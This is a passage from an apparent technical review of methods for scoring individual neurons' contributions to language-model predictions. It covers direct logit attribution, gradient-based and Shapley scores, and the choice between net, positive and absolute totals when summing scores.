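For each prompt, they then disabled the 1,000 shallow feed-forward neurons that did most to activate the attention value neurons. The answer lost about 95% of its probability in both models, compared with 1.1% when they disabled 1,000 random neurons. The smallest loss was 88%, for months, and the largest was 99%, for capitals, both in GPT2-large. In Llama-7B, 1,000 neurons are 0.28% of all feed-forward neurons, and their direct scores alone would have given little reason to think most of them mattered.

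The result shows that a ranking by direct contribution can miss important neurons. It is weaker evidence that these neurons are specific to the fact in question. Damage in the early layers affects everything computed later, and random neurons make a weak control because most of them matter little for any prediction. Equally active neurons from the same early layers, or the query neurons of an unrelated prompt, would be a stronger control.

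*ACE* (2025) adapts both scores for editing facts that a model must combine in several steps. It sums the query scores within each layer to find the layers that do most to activate the value neurons.

### Reading a middle layer with the final output matrix

Log-probability increase uses the output matrix to calculate *p* from the state at the neuron's own layer, where the model makes no prediction. Reading a middle layer this way is called the logit lens, after a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it assumes that the state is already in the format the output matrix is built for. Direct logit attribution avoids this assumption because it uses the matrix to divide up the final logit, which the model does calculate with that matrix.

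Early states often don't yet point toward the model's answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early-layer readings mostly favour the ten most frequent tokens, and that rarer, more fitting tokens replace them in later layers. In Oskin's twelve-layer model, the residual stream doesn't begin to point toward the token the model will predict until layer eight.

This affects the score through the deduction for competitors. If an early reading gives most of the probability to "the" and "of", a neuron gets credit for raising "Paris" relative to those words, even if the main competitor in the final output is "London". The neuron's direct contribution to the final logits is calculated correctly, but it is compared with the wrong alternatives.

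One remedy is the tuned lens, a small translation trained for each layer so that the layer's reading matches the final prediction as closely as possible. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* describes it as more faithful, especially in early layers. Oskin objects that a trained translation is a second model to understand, and instead measures how each layer represents a token by inserting the token into many texts and averaging the layer's inputs.

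The choice makes a large difference for finding what activates a neuron. Comparing a neuron's input weights with these averages recovered 58.9% of its eight strongest triggers, while reading the weights through the output vocabulary recovered 7%. Chance would give 1.6%.

A similar mismatch may explain why Yu and Ananiadou could interpret most value neurons but few query neurons. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the output matrix and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens. A value neuron in layer 29 of GPT2-large gave Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and other countries, while a query neuron in layer 0 gave words such as "Lion", "Liver" and "riot". Later neurons, not the output matrix, read most of what a query neuron writes, so its output could carry information they use even if its top tokens seem unrelated.

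### Effects that direct scores leave out

Direct logit attribution holds the normalisation factor *s* fixed, although removing a component would change it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this causes for attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recalculated *s*, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the attribution. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model they had retrained to work without normalisation, the error was zero.

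The relative error is no smaller for single neurons, even though they are much smaller than heads. If a neuron accounts for 0.1% of the stream's length, removing it lowers *s* by about 0.1% and raises a logit of 20 by about 0.02. That increase can easily be as large as the neuron's own contribution.

Some neurons affect the answer mainly through the normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which change the length of the stream while barely favouring any particular token, and so make the whole distribution flatter or sharper. With *s* held fixed, some of them had only a small fraction of their full effect. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, predictions got worse in the original model but not in the version without normalisation. Entropy neurons can therefore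 change the answer's probability substantially even though direct logit attribution scores them near zero.

Even with *s* recalculated, a direct score leaves out indirect effects through later layers. Measuring those takes other methods, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes. Oskin's results suggest that direct scores are still informative about the components they pick out. The share of the logit credited to a component correlated at 0.60 with how much the prediction lost when Oskin deleted that component. Deleting a component with less than 5% of the total lowered the prediction by about a third of a logit, and deleting one with more than 15% lowered it by over two logits.

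The scores were less reliable for comparing layers. In the same model, the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. So Yu and Ananiadou's finding that the most important value layers are all deep shows where the model writes its answer, but much of the computation that determines the answer may happen earlier.

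## Scoring neurons by gradients and by single knockouts

Knocking out a single neuron measures its total effect, including the changes in later layers that a direct score leaves out. Researchers often judge scores that take less compute by how well they predict this effect.

This reference measurement needs one run per neuron. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, timed a gradient calculation, which takes one forward and one backward pass, at about 0.15 seconds in Llama2-7B. That model has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, the same number as Llama-7B. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a forward pass should take about 0.05 seconds. Knocking out every neuron in turn should then take about five hours for one prompt and about 640 days for Yu and Ananiadou's 3,141 prompts. Parallel runs shorten the wait but don't reduce the computation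 much, and the total grows with the length of the prompt if neurons at earlier positions count too. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons, once per position, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Kramár and colleagues take it from a second prompt, a procedure known as activation patching. In one example, the model has to name Barcelona's country in the first prompt and Beijing's in the second. They replace one neuron's activation in the Barcelona run with its activation from the Beijing run, and measure how much less likely "Spain" becomes. A neuron that is equally active for both cities scores zero.

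### Activation times gradient

The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron is a slope: how fast the output changes as the neuron's activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes the updates in training, starts at the output and works back through the layers with the chain rule. One backward pass gives the slopes for all neurons. The estimated effect of replacing activation *a* with *a′* is then

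(a − a′) × slope

If *a′* is zero, the score is activation times gradient, so a neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.15 scores 0.6. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the version that takes *a′* from a second prompt. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are.

The slope includes every path from the neuron to the output, so this score estimates the total effect. In the four-neuron network from the background section, Trigger correctly scores 4, although its direct effect is zero. Main scores 3, although knocking it out doesn't lower the output. In the intact network, Spare is exactly at its threshold, where software conventionally sets the slope to zero, so the gradient doesn't reflect that Spare would switch on if Main were removed.

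Main's score is wrong because a slope describes only small changes, while a knockout is a large one. Suppose a neuron with activation *y* = 2 feeds a function that returns *y* up to a maximum of 1:

z = min(y, 1)

Zeroing the neuron lowers *z* from 1 to 0, but the function is flat, or saturated, at *y* = 2, so the slope and the score are both zero. The score can also be too high. Suppose a function returns *y* − 1, but never less than zero. If *y* is 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the score is 1.1, which is eleven times the effect of a knockout. Both examples come from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), with small errors in the printed versions corrected.

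### Integrated gradients and "knowledge neurons"

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along a path from a baseline, often zero, to the actual value. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 while *y* rises from 0 to 1, and 0 while *y* rises from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. In the other example, the slope is 1 only over the last eleventh of the path, so the score is 1.1 × 1/11 = 0.1, which is also correct.

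Dai and colleagues used this method to find their knowledge neurons in BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a blank in a sentence. For each neuron, they measured the slope of the correct answer's probability at 20 evenly spaced values between zero and the neuron's actual activation, then multiplied the average slope by that activation.

If only one neuron's activation changes and everything after it responds, integrating the gradient gives the change in probability between the two ends of the path. The exact score therefore equals the effect of zeroing the neuron, which one extra run would measure without approximation. Integrated gradients save work only when many neurons change together, because each backward pass then covers all of them. Dai and colleagues' formula changes one neuron at a time. For BERT's 36,864 neurons, 20 steps and nine prompts, that would take 6.6 million passes, yet they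 report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact. Their program therefore presumably scaled many neurons at once.

Integrated gradients can give different scores when neurons vary together rather than one at a time. Suppose two neurons, each with an activation of 1, feed the function min(y₁ + y₂, 1). Zeroing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has a knockout effect of zero. Integrated gradients also gives each a score of zero if the other stays at 1. If both rise from 0 to 1 together, the output's slope with respect to each neuron is 1 until they reach 0.5 and 0 after that. The slope averages 0.5, so each neuron scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole output.

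Dai and colleagues narrowed the scored neurons to about four per fact in two steps. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then compared about nine wordings of the same fact and kept the neurons that appeared for more than 70% of them, to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words. They adjusted this second threshold for each type of fact until the average number of neurons fell between two and five. The reported average of 4.13 is therefore largely a result of the chosen range and isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in four neurons.

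Which neurons are selected is more informative than how many. Two facts of different types, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 0.09 neurons on average. When Dai and colleagues instead ranked neurons by activation size, with the same thresholds, such pairs shared 1.92 of about four neurons, and suppressing the neurons had almost no effect on the answer. Activation size evidently picked out neurons that are active on most prompts.

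They also tested the neurons on text from the web. The average activation was 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject, with random words blanked out. Because the blanks differed, the neurons could be responding to a blank that calls for a city, say, and not to the particular fact.

### Conductance

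Dhamdhere and colleagues compute their own score, conductance, by changing the model's input instead of changing its neurons directly. They move the input in small steps from a baseline, such as a black image or a vector of zeros, to the actual input, and let every neuron change as it normally would. At each step, they multiply the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that neuron. The sum of these products is the neuron's conductance.

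The conductances of all units in one layer add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses every feed-forward layer, so the conductances of the neurons in one such layer make up only part of that difference, and the rest comes through the residual stream.

The original method of calculating conductance was slow enough that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer itself, along the path the layer follows as the input changes, so standard gradient software can calculate it.

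A later variant, which Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs, also moves the input but multiplies the neuron's total change by its average slope. The result can differ from conductance. Suppose a neuron rises from 0 to 4 in the first of four steps and then stays there, and the slope is 1 in that step and 0 afterwards. Its conductance is 4 × 1 = 4, while the variant gives 4 × 0.25 = 1. Studies that report "integrated gradients" for neurons may therefore have computed different quantities.

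### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, avoid the repeated backward passes by changing what the single backward pass computes. The model first runs normally. The backward pass then treats certain quantities from that run as constants:

- **Normalisation.** The number by which each normalisation divides the stream stays fixed.
- **Attention.** The weights that determine how much a head draws on each position stay fixed.
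- **Activation functions.** Many models use functions that multiply the input *x* by a factor between 0 and 1 that itself depends on *x*. That factor stays fixed.
- **Gates.** In models such as Llama, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. The backward pass halves the slope for each of them.

With these quantities frozen, the model is linear on this prompt, so the slopes are constant along any path and one backward pass is enough. For the saturated function, freezing the ratio of output to input gives 1/2 instead of a slope of zero. Multiplying this by the activation of 2 gives 1, the same score as integrated gradients.

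The halving prevents double counting. If a gate multiplies 2 by 3, the output is 6. The slope with respect to the 2 is 3, and the slope with respect to the 3 is 2, so value times slope gives 6 for each factor and 12 in total. Halving gives each factor 3, and these scores add up to the output. Arora and colleagues prove that this rule conserves the total score from layer to layer.

Freezing also leaves some of a neuron's effects out of its score. A neuron may matter because it changes where a later head attends, but this effect isn't counted when the attention weights are fixed. Freezing the final normalisation likewise leaves out most of the effect of entropy neurons, which act mainly through it.

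Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and only 0.006 for the plain gradient. This doesn't show that activation times gradient fails for neurons, because the units here were the outputs of whole feed-forward layers at each position. Replacing the output of an entire layer is a much larger change than replacing one neuron, so the gradient is a less reliable estimate of its effect.

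### Neurons that gradient scores miss

Checking the highest-scoring neurons with real knockouts will reveal any that don't matter. Neurons that matter but score low are a bigger problem, because nobody will check them. Kramár and colleagues studied two causes of these misses, saturation and cancellation, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their improved method, AtP\*, addresses both.

Saturation was most common in attention. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one position, a small change in its query or key has almost no effect on the weights, but replacing the whole vector can still redirect the head completely. AtP\* therefore recomputes the attention weights with the replacement query or key, and uses the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes. The correction is unnecessary for a feed-forward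 neuron's own nonlinearity, because the score uses the activation after it, although functions in later layers can still saturate.

Cancellation occurs when a neuron helps the answer along one path and hurts it along another. Suppose its direct effect is 10 and its effect through one later layer is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the second effect by 5%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, one-twentieth of the true value.

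The remedy, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. Suppose the model in the example has 32 layers. Blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives zero, and the other 30 passes give 0.025 each. AtP\* adds up the absolute values and divides by 31, the number of layers minus one, which gives 0.35. This is still too low, but it may be high enough for the neuron to be selected for checking.

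In a prompt about a country, two of the three neurons that GradDrop helped most had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect paths.

GradDrop can't guarantee that it finds every important neuron, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the top 1,024 neurons, say, and proceed as follows:

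1. Choose a random subset of the remaining neurons, patch all of them at once and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
2. For each neuron, subtract the average effect of the runs that left it alone from the average effect of the runs that patched it. If effects add up, the difference estimates the neuron's own effect.
3. Use the variation between runs to calculate an upper confidence limit for each neuron. The highest of these limits is the bound on the largest missed effect.

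The test can take far fewer runs than patching the remaining neurons one by one, because every run provides information about all of them. But the bound applies to each missed neuron separately. If 350,000 neurons could each have an effect of up to 0.001, together they could add up to 350. The test can therefore rule out a single missed neuron with a large effect, but it can't show that the top neurons account for most of the prediction.

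### Averaging over subsets

A single knockout always removes a neuron from an otherwise intact network, so a neuron with a backup appears not to matter. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, instead measure what each neuron adds to every possible subset of the others. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. Starting with all neurons knocked out, one could restore them one at a time in any order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in performance when it is restored, over all possible orders.

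For the two neurons that feed min(y₁ + y₂, 1), whichever returns first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 0.5. In the four-neuron network, the scores for the logit of "Paris" compare as follows:

| Neuron | Direct effect | Single knockout | Activation × gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Main | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
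| Spare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the Shapley value gives Spare any credit, and it gives Main and Spare equal values because either can do the job. The values add up to 4, the neurons' total contribution to the logit. But the Shapley value doesn't show how the logit changes when a particular neuron is removed. Minor and Main have the same value, yet removing Minor from the intact network lowers the logit by 1, while removing Main doesn't change it.

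Exact calculation is infeasible for a language model like Llama-7B, because the number of subsets of its 352,256 neurons has about 106,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou instead remove neurons one by one in randomly sampled orders, and they take two shortcuts. They stop removing neurons once performance has collapsed, because further removals would change little, and they stop sampling a neuron once it is clear whether it belongs in the top 100. In an image network with 2,976 filters (groups of neurons that apply the same pattern across an image), plain sampling needed about 100,000 samples, and the second shortcut reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters. At 10,000 samples per neuron, Llama-7B would need 3.5 billion runs.

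The ranking worked well in image networks. Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 by their contribution to overall accuracy. Removing the top ten lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. These filters matter for recognising images in general, so the result doesn't show how many filters a single prediction depends on.

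### How the scores compare

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with the effect of removing one filter at a time from an image network. The correlation with that effect was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation size. They note that the test favours the gradient, since removing a single filter is much like measuring a slope. They also tested only the ten filters with the highest conductance for each image, a narrow selection that could have lowered conductance's correlation.

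Conductance was better at finding filters that characterise a category. Classifiers that used only five filters to distinguish five categories were right 69% of the time with filters chosen by conductance, 57% with activation times gradient and 47% with activation size. With 20 filters, conductance's lead over activation times gradient shrank to about three percentage points.

Shilov and colleagues made the broadest comparison of scores for neurons in a current type of language model, and found that activation size did no better than shuffled neurons. For each of their eight scores, the table shows the share of 852,263 prompts on which some group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B passed their knockout tests.

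| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| activation × gradient, log probability of the top token | 9.94% |
| standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| activation × gradient, log probability of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| activation × gradient, margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| gradient alone | 6.31% |
| activation size × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| activation size | 2.72% |
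| standardised activation | 2.53% |
| neurons shuffled between groups | 2.91% |

Using the activation as well as the gradient helped considerably, while the choice of output made less difference. The margin may have done worse partly because the test measures changes in the whole distribution of next tokens rather than in the gap between the top two. The percentages also depend on how well the grouping worked, so they measure each score's accuracy only indirectly.

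Shilov and colleagues checked the score more directly by testing whether it finds neurons that were already known. Feucht and colleagues had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that help the model add numbers. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest scores (activation times gradient) on addition prompts included 17 of the 28. A random choice of 40 from the layer's 14,336 neurons would include fewer than one on average. The score recovered 20 of 26 such neurons for questions about hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. It missed 11 addition neurons even though the search was limited to the layer that contains them. Feucht and colleagues had selected neurons by how their output vectors align with directions used in arithmetic, so some of the missed neurons may have little effect individually.

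Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on their singular and plural sentences in Llama-3.1-8B. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP gave nearly ideal results on both the keeping test and the removal test, while integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well. RelP also needed less computation, using one backward pass instead of ten, and it kept its advantage when neurons were scored without a second prompt. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP had a smaller advantage for neurons and that the two methods performed about equally for learned features. These tests measure whole sets of neurons, so a set can do well even if some neurons' scores don't match their individual knockout effects.

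Zhao and colleagues raised and lowered the activations of randomly chosen neurons in seven models, one neuron at a time, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, this probability changed almost linearly with the shift for more than 90% of neurons in six of the models, and for 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. About half of the neurons raised the probability and half lowered it.

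They then tried to predict the slopes of these lines. Their own score, NeurGrad, is the gradient multiplied by the sign of the activation. The results for Llama2-7B were:

| Score | Correlation with measured slope | Time per calculation |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | 0.30 | 0.15 s |
| integrated gradients | 0.54 | 19.3 s |
| log-probability increase | 0.65 | 6.1 s |
| NeurGrad | 0.81 | 0.16 s |

The poor result for the gradient is puzzling, because the slope of a smooth function over small shifts is its gradient. In the smaller of two BERT models the correlation was −0.89, which approximation error can't explain. The sign correction would make sense if a positive shift in the experiment increased the magnitude of an activation, making negative activations more negative. When Zhao and colleagues ignored signs, the gradient's average correlation with the measured slopes was 0.96.

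NeurGrad estimates the effect of changing a neuron's activation by one unit, while integrated gradients and log-probability increase estimate how much the neuron's current activation contributes. A neuron with a steep slope and an activation near zero therefore scores high on NeurGrad and low on the other two. Without its sign term, NeurGrad is just the gradient, which explained fewer prompts than activation times gradient in Shilov and colleagues' test. Zhao and colleagues found that the slopes are spread over nearly all neurons, but a few very active neurons could still contribute most of a prediction.

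They also tested whether effects add up across neurons. For each prompt, they shifted between 1 and 4,096 random neurons by up to 0.5 in the direction that should raise the answer's probability. Shifting more neurons had a larger effect, but the predictions became less accurate as interactions between neurons grew. Larger shifts also made the predictions less accurate. With 4,096 neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still at least 0.7 in both BERT and Llama2-7B. The effect of knocking out the top neurons is harder to predict, since a knockout removes the full activations of neurons chosen for their large effects.

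### Choosing a score

Activation times gradient is a good first filter for finding candidates among hundreds of thousands of neurons. Actually knocking out each of the top 1,000 would then take about a minute, at 0.05 seconds per knockout. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. They consider the plain gradient version sufficient for neurons scored over many pairs, because cancellation tends to differ from pair to pair. They suggest real patching for whole layers, since the changes are too large for a gradient to predict reliably.

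Dividing a prediction among neurons requires scores that add up to a known total. RelP and conductance provide such scores, but single knockouts don't. RelP takes less compute than conductance, but is a poor choice if the neurons being studied work by redirecting attention. The slope is the relevant score for steering the output with small changes in activation. In Llama2-7B, small shifts to the top 1, 4 or 16 neurons ranked by NeurGrad raised the answer's probability more than the same shifts to neurons chosen by integrated gradients or log-probability increase.

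None of the scores that are quick to compute reliably finds neurons that substitute for one another, such as the six vowel neurons that Shilov and colleagues could remove one at a time with almost no damage. Shapley values are designed for this case, and they become practical once another score has produced a short list. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets. Testing them all at 0.05 seconds per run would take about 15 hours, and testing a sample would take much less.

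## Adding up the scores: a share of which total?

After scoring the neurons, researchers often add up the scores of the top ones and express the sum as a share of a total. Much of the disagreement about how many neurons matter comes from this step, because many neurons have negative scores and there are three ways to treat them. The net total adds all the scores, with negative scores reducing the sum. The positive total leaves out the negative scores. The absolute total adds the sizes of all the scores, ignoring their signs.

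Suppose two neurons score 3 and 1, ten others score 0.5 each, and another ten score −0.5 each. The net total is 4, the positive total is 9 and the absolute total is 14. The two highest-scoring neurons account for 100% of the net total, 44% of the positive total and 29% of the absolute total. It takes 2 of the 22 neurons to reach 90% of the net total, 11 to reach 90% of the positive total and 20 to reach 90% of the absolute total.

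### The sums for factual prompts

Yu and Ananiadou added up their log-probability increases, which measure how much each neuron raises the logarithm of the answer's probability at its own layer. For prompts whose answer is a language, the sums were:

| | All neurons (net) | Positive only | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, feed-forward | 2.5 | 77.4 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama-7B, attention | 6.7 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
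| GPT2-large, feed-forward | 0.0 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT2-large, attention | 7.3 | 28.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

The scores of the top 100 feed-forward neurons in Llama-7B add up to 6.4, which is 256% of the net total (2.5) but only 8% of the positive total (77.4). The negative scores must add up to 2.5 − 77.4 = −74.9, so the absolute total is 77.4 + 74.9 = 152.3, and the top 100 make up 4% of it.

A share can exceed 100% because the running sum can exceed the total, which is 2.5 here. The sum passes 2.5 before the 100th neuron in the ranking, reaches 8.2 at the 200th, and peaks at 77.4 at the last neuron with a positive score. The negative scores then bring it back down to 2.5.

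For GPT2-large, the published feed-forward net total is 0.0, so a share of it is undefined. That figure is rounded, and the true value could be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. Depending on its sign, the top 100 neurons would hold more than 8,000% of the net total or less than −8,000%. They hold 6% of the positive total. The zero means only that the feed-forward neurons' scores for and against the answer balance, and these neurons may still influence language facts.

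Positive and negative scores cancel less among attention neurons than among feed-forward neurons. In Llama-7B, the negative scores of attention neurons add up to 3 to 9 times the net total, depending on the type of answer, compared with 10 to 30 times for feed-forward neurons. Shares of the net total are therefore less erratic for attention neurons. For language facts, the top 200 attention neurons account for 75% of the net total and 16% of the positive total.

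### Do the top neurons match the whole?

Yu and Ananiadou conclude that, in both models, the top 200 attention neurons and the top 100 feed-forward neurons have a summed score similar to that of all neurons. As a test of this claim, the table shows the top neurons' sum as a percentage of the net total. The "both" columns combine the two groups, which are the 300 neurons in Yu and Ananiadou's main knockout experiment.

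| Answer | Llama-7B attention | Llama-7B feed-forward | Llama-7B both | GPT2-large attention | GPT2-large feed-forward | GPT2-large both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| language | 75% | 256% | 124% | 78% | undefined | 136% |
| capital | 80% | 124% | 101% | 79% | 242% | 115% |
| country | 72% | 153% | 100% | 77% | 307% | 118% |
| colour | 103% | 124% | 115% | 111% | 172% | 136% |
| number | 125% | 102% | 108% | 109% | 103% | 105% |
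| month | 76% | 250% | 135% | 86% | 247% | 135% |

"Similar" fairly describes the attention neurons. For the feed-forward neurons, it is accurate for numbers but overstated for most other types. In GPT2-large, the top 100 feed-forward neurons have scores that sum to at least 1.7 times the net total for every type except numbers. Pooling the two groups gives shares of between 100% and 136%, because the feed-forward excess offsets the attention shortfall.

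The match also depends on the cut-offs. With 100 neurons of each kind, the attention share for language facts in Llama-7B would fall to 52%. With 200 of each, the feed-forward share would rise to 328%.

The same 300 neurons hold between 8% and 11% of the positive total for every type of answer in both models. The statement is roughly true of the net total because the scores of the remaining neurons, more than a million counting attention neurons at every position, nearly cancel. It does not mean that the 300 neurons provide nearly all the support for the answer.

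### Counting components instead of shares

One can also fix the share and count the neurons needed to reach it. Oskin did this for 115 predictions of a small model with 46,080 components (feed-forward neurons and attention channels), scoring each component by its direct contribution to the logit. With the same scores, the median number of components needed to reach 90% was 53 (0.1% of the model) for the net total, 11,974 (26%) for the positive total and 23,971 (52%) for the absolute total.

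The absolute count is almost exactly twice the positive one, as one would expect if the contributions against the prediction are about as numerous and as large as those for it.

Oskin repeated the comparison of net and absolute totals on twelve models trained by other organisations. Five of them are:

| Model | Components | 90% of the net total | 90% of the absolute total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
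| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 46,080 | 81 (0.18%) | 21,390 (46%) | 264 |
| OPT, 125 million | 46,080 | 31 (0.07%) | 3,291 (7%) | 106 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 315,392 | 162 (0.05%) | 122,212 (39%) | 752 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 589,824 | 330 (0.06%) | 194,783 (33%) | 590 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 630,784 | 191 (0.03%) | 210,394 (33%) | 1,102 |

The choice of total can reverse a comparison between models. Mistral needs more components than Qwen2.5 when measured against the net total, but fewer when measured against the absolute total. OPT has by far the least cancellation of the twelve models. It is also the only one that uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative inputs with zero, so many of its feed-forward neurons probably contribute nothing on a given prompt.

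When shares are measured against the net total, the number of components needed changes little from one high target to another. In the five models where Oskin varied the target, reaching 80% took about four-fifths as many components as reaching 90%, and reaching 99% took about a fifth more than 90%. This stability offers limited reassurance, because the net total can be small compared with the contributions that make it up. In Oskin's main model, the contributions against the prediction added up to about 20 times the net total, so those in favour must have added up to about 21 times. The running sum is still climbing steeply when it passes the net total, so it soon gets from 80% to 99% of that total.

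### The argument for the net total

Oskin considers the absolute count wrong as a measure of how many components a prediction depends on, because it treats contributions against the prediction as part of what produces it. This argument would be weak if those contributions came from an organised group of components whose function is to suppress the predicted token or promote a competing one, because leaving that group out would hide half of the mechanism.

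To look for rivals, Oskin collected 100 pairs of text positions for each of six models. The two positions in a pair shared their last four tokens, but the model confidently predicted a different token at each, so each position had a winning token and a plausible loser. In at least 95% of pairs, the components raised the loser's logit on balance. The loser lost because they raised the winner's logit more, by a median of three to five logits.

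Removing eight of the components that promoted the winner changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs. Removing eight that pushed against the loser made the loser win in only 8% to 26%, and Oskin reports that doing the same for any other token would have helped it just as much. The search therefore found no components dedicated to suppressing a particular competitor. It covered only positions with two strong candidates, and a group that suppresses many tokens would not appear specific to the loser.

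A more direct argument against the positive total is that, in the same data, it barely depends on the token. The losing token had 94% to 99% of the winner's positive total, and another competitor, drawn from the model's 50 most probable tokens, had 88% to 98%. The net total varied more between tokens. The loser had 63% to 84% of the winner's net total, the other competitor had 43% to 79%, and a random token from the vocabulary had about zero. Most of the positive total for "Paris" would therefore be there for "London" too, so dividing by it measures a neuron against a large amount of activity that has little to do with this answer.

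If so, the cancelling contributions may maintain the residual stream, as Oskin suggests, by carrying information between layers and keeping it organised. Oskin's evidence is that a linear transformation of the stream entering a layer, the same for every prompt, accounted for 74% of what the layer added to the stream at the median layer. When Oskin replaced one layer's entire output with the transformation's prediction, the model still chose the same token a median of 92% of the time.

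This fits the idea that much of a layer's work is generic. But the transformation describes the layer's whole output, including the top components, so it doesn't show that the cancelling contributions specifically are maintenance. Replacing one layer at a time is also a mild test, since the other layers still run normally.

### The case for the positive and absolute totals

Measuring the top neurons' score as a share of the net total assumes that negative scores cancel only the contributions of lower-ranked neurons. In Llama-7B, on language facts, the positive scores sum to 77.4 and the negative scores to -74.9, which leaves a net total of 2.5. The top 100 neurons have a combined score of 6.4. If the negative scores instead reduced every positive score by the same proportion, the top 100 would keep 0.2 of the 2.5, or 8%, which is also their share of the positive total.

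Addition alone can't settle which assumption is better. Oskin's finding that the positive total is nearly the same for competing tokens gives some reason to treat the cancelling part as separate from the answer. But the neurons with positive scores outside the top 200 add up to 69.2, enough to form 27 separate groups that each hold 100% of the net total, so a set that holds 100% is far from unique. The other neurons also aren't negligible just because their scores cancel as a whole, since removing only the ones that favour the answer would leave a large imbalance.

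Shares of the positive total always lie between 0% and 100% and never fall as one adds more neurons in ranked order. The total approaches zero only if almost nothing supports the answer, so a researcher can compare shares across prompts without a few near-zero denominators dominating the result. The study of negation mentioned in the background section used this total.

The absolute total is useful for a different purpose, measuring how widely the model's activity on a prompt is spread across neurons, whether they push toward the answer or against it. A count that uses this total should rank neurons by the size of their scores, ignoring sign. When neurons are ranked by signed score instead, the running sum for language facts in Llama-7B never exceeds 51% of the absolute total, because the neurons that push hardest against the answer come last.

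Unlike the net total, the positive and absolute totals have the weakness that they depend on how finely one divides the model. Suppose an attention channel contributes 3 to the logit from one position in the prompt and −2 from another. Counted once, it adds 1 to all three totals. Counted separately at each position, as Yu and Ananiadou count attention neurons, it adds 3 to the positive total and 5 to the absolute total, but still 1 to the net total. Similarly, adding two neurons with identical inputs and opposite output vectors to a feed-forward layer would increase the positive and absolute totals without changing the model's predictions.

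### When the scores really add up

All of these shares are meaningful only if the scores of several neurons can be added together. Direct logit contributions can be added if the normalisation factor is held at its value from the original run. Oskin's net total is the sum of the contributions from all feed-forward neurons and attention channels. It excludes the contribution of the token's original vector, so 90% of the net total is not quite 90% of the logit. Knocking out a group of neurons usually has a smaller effect than the sum of their scores, because the remaining neurons partly compensate.

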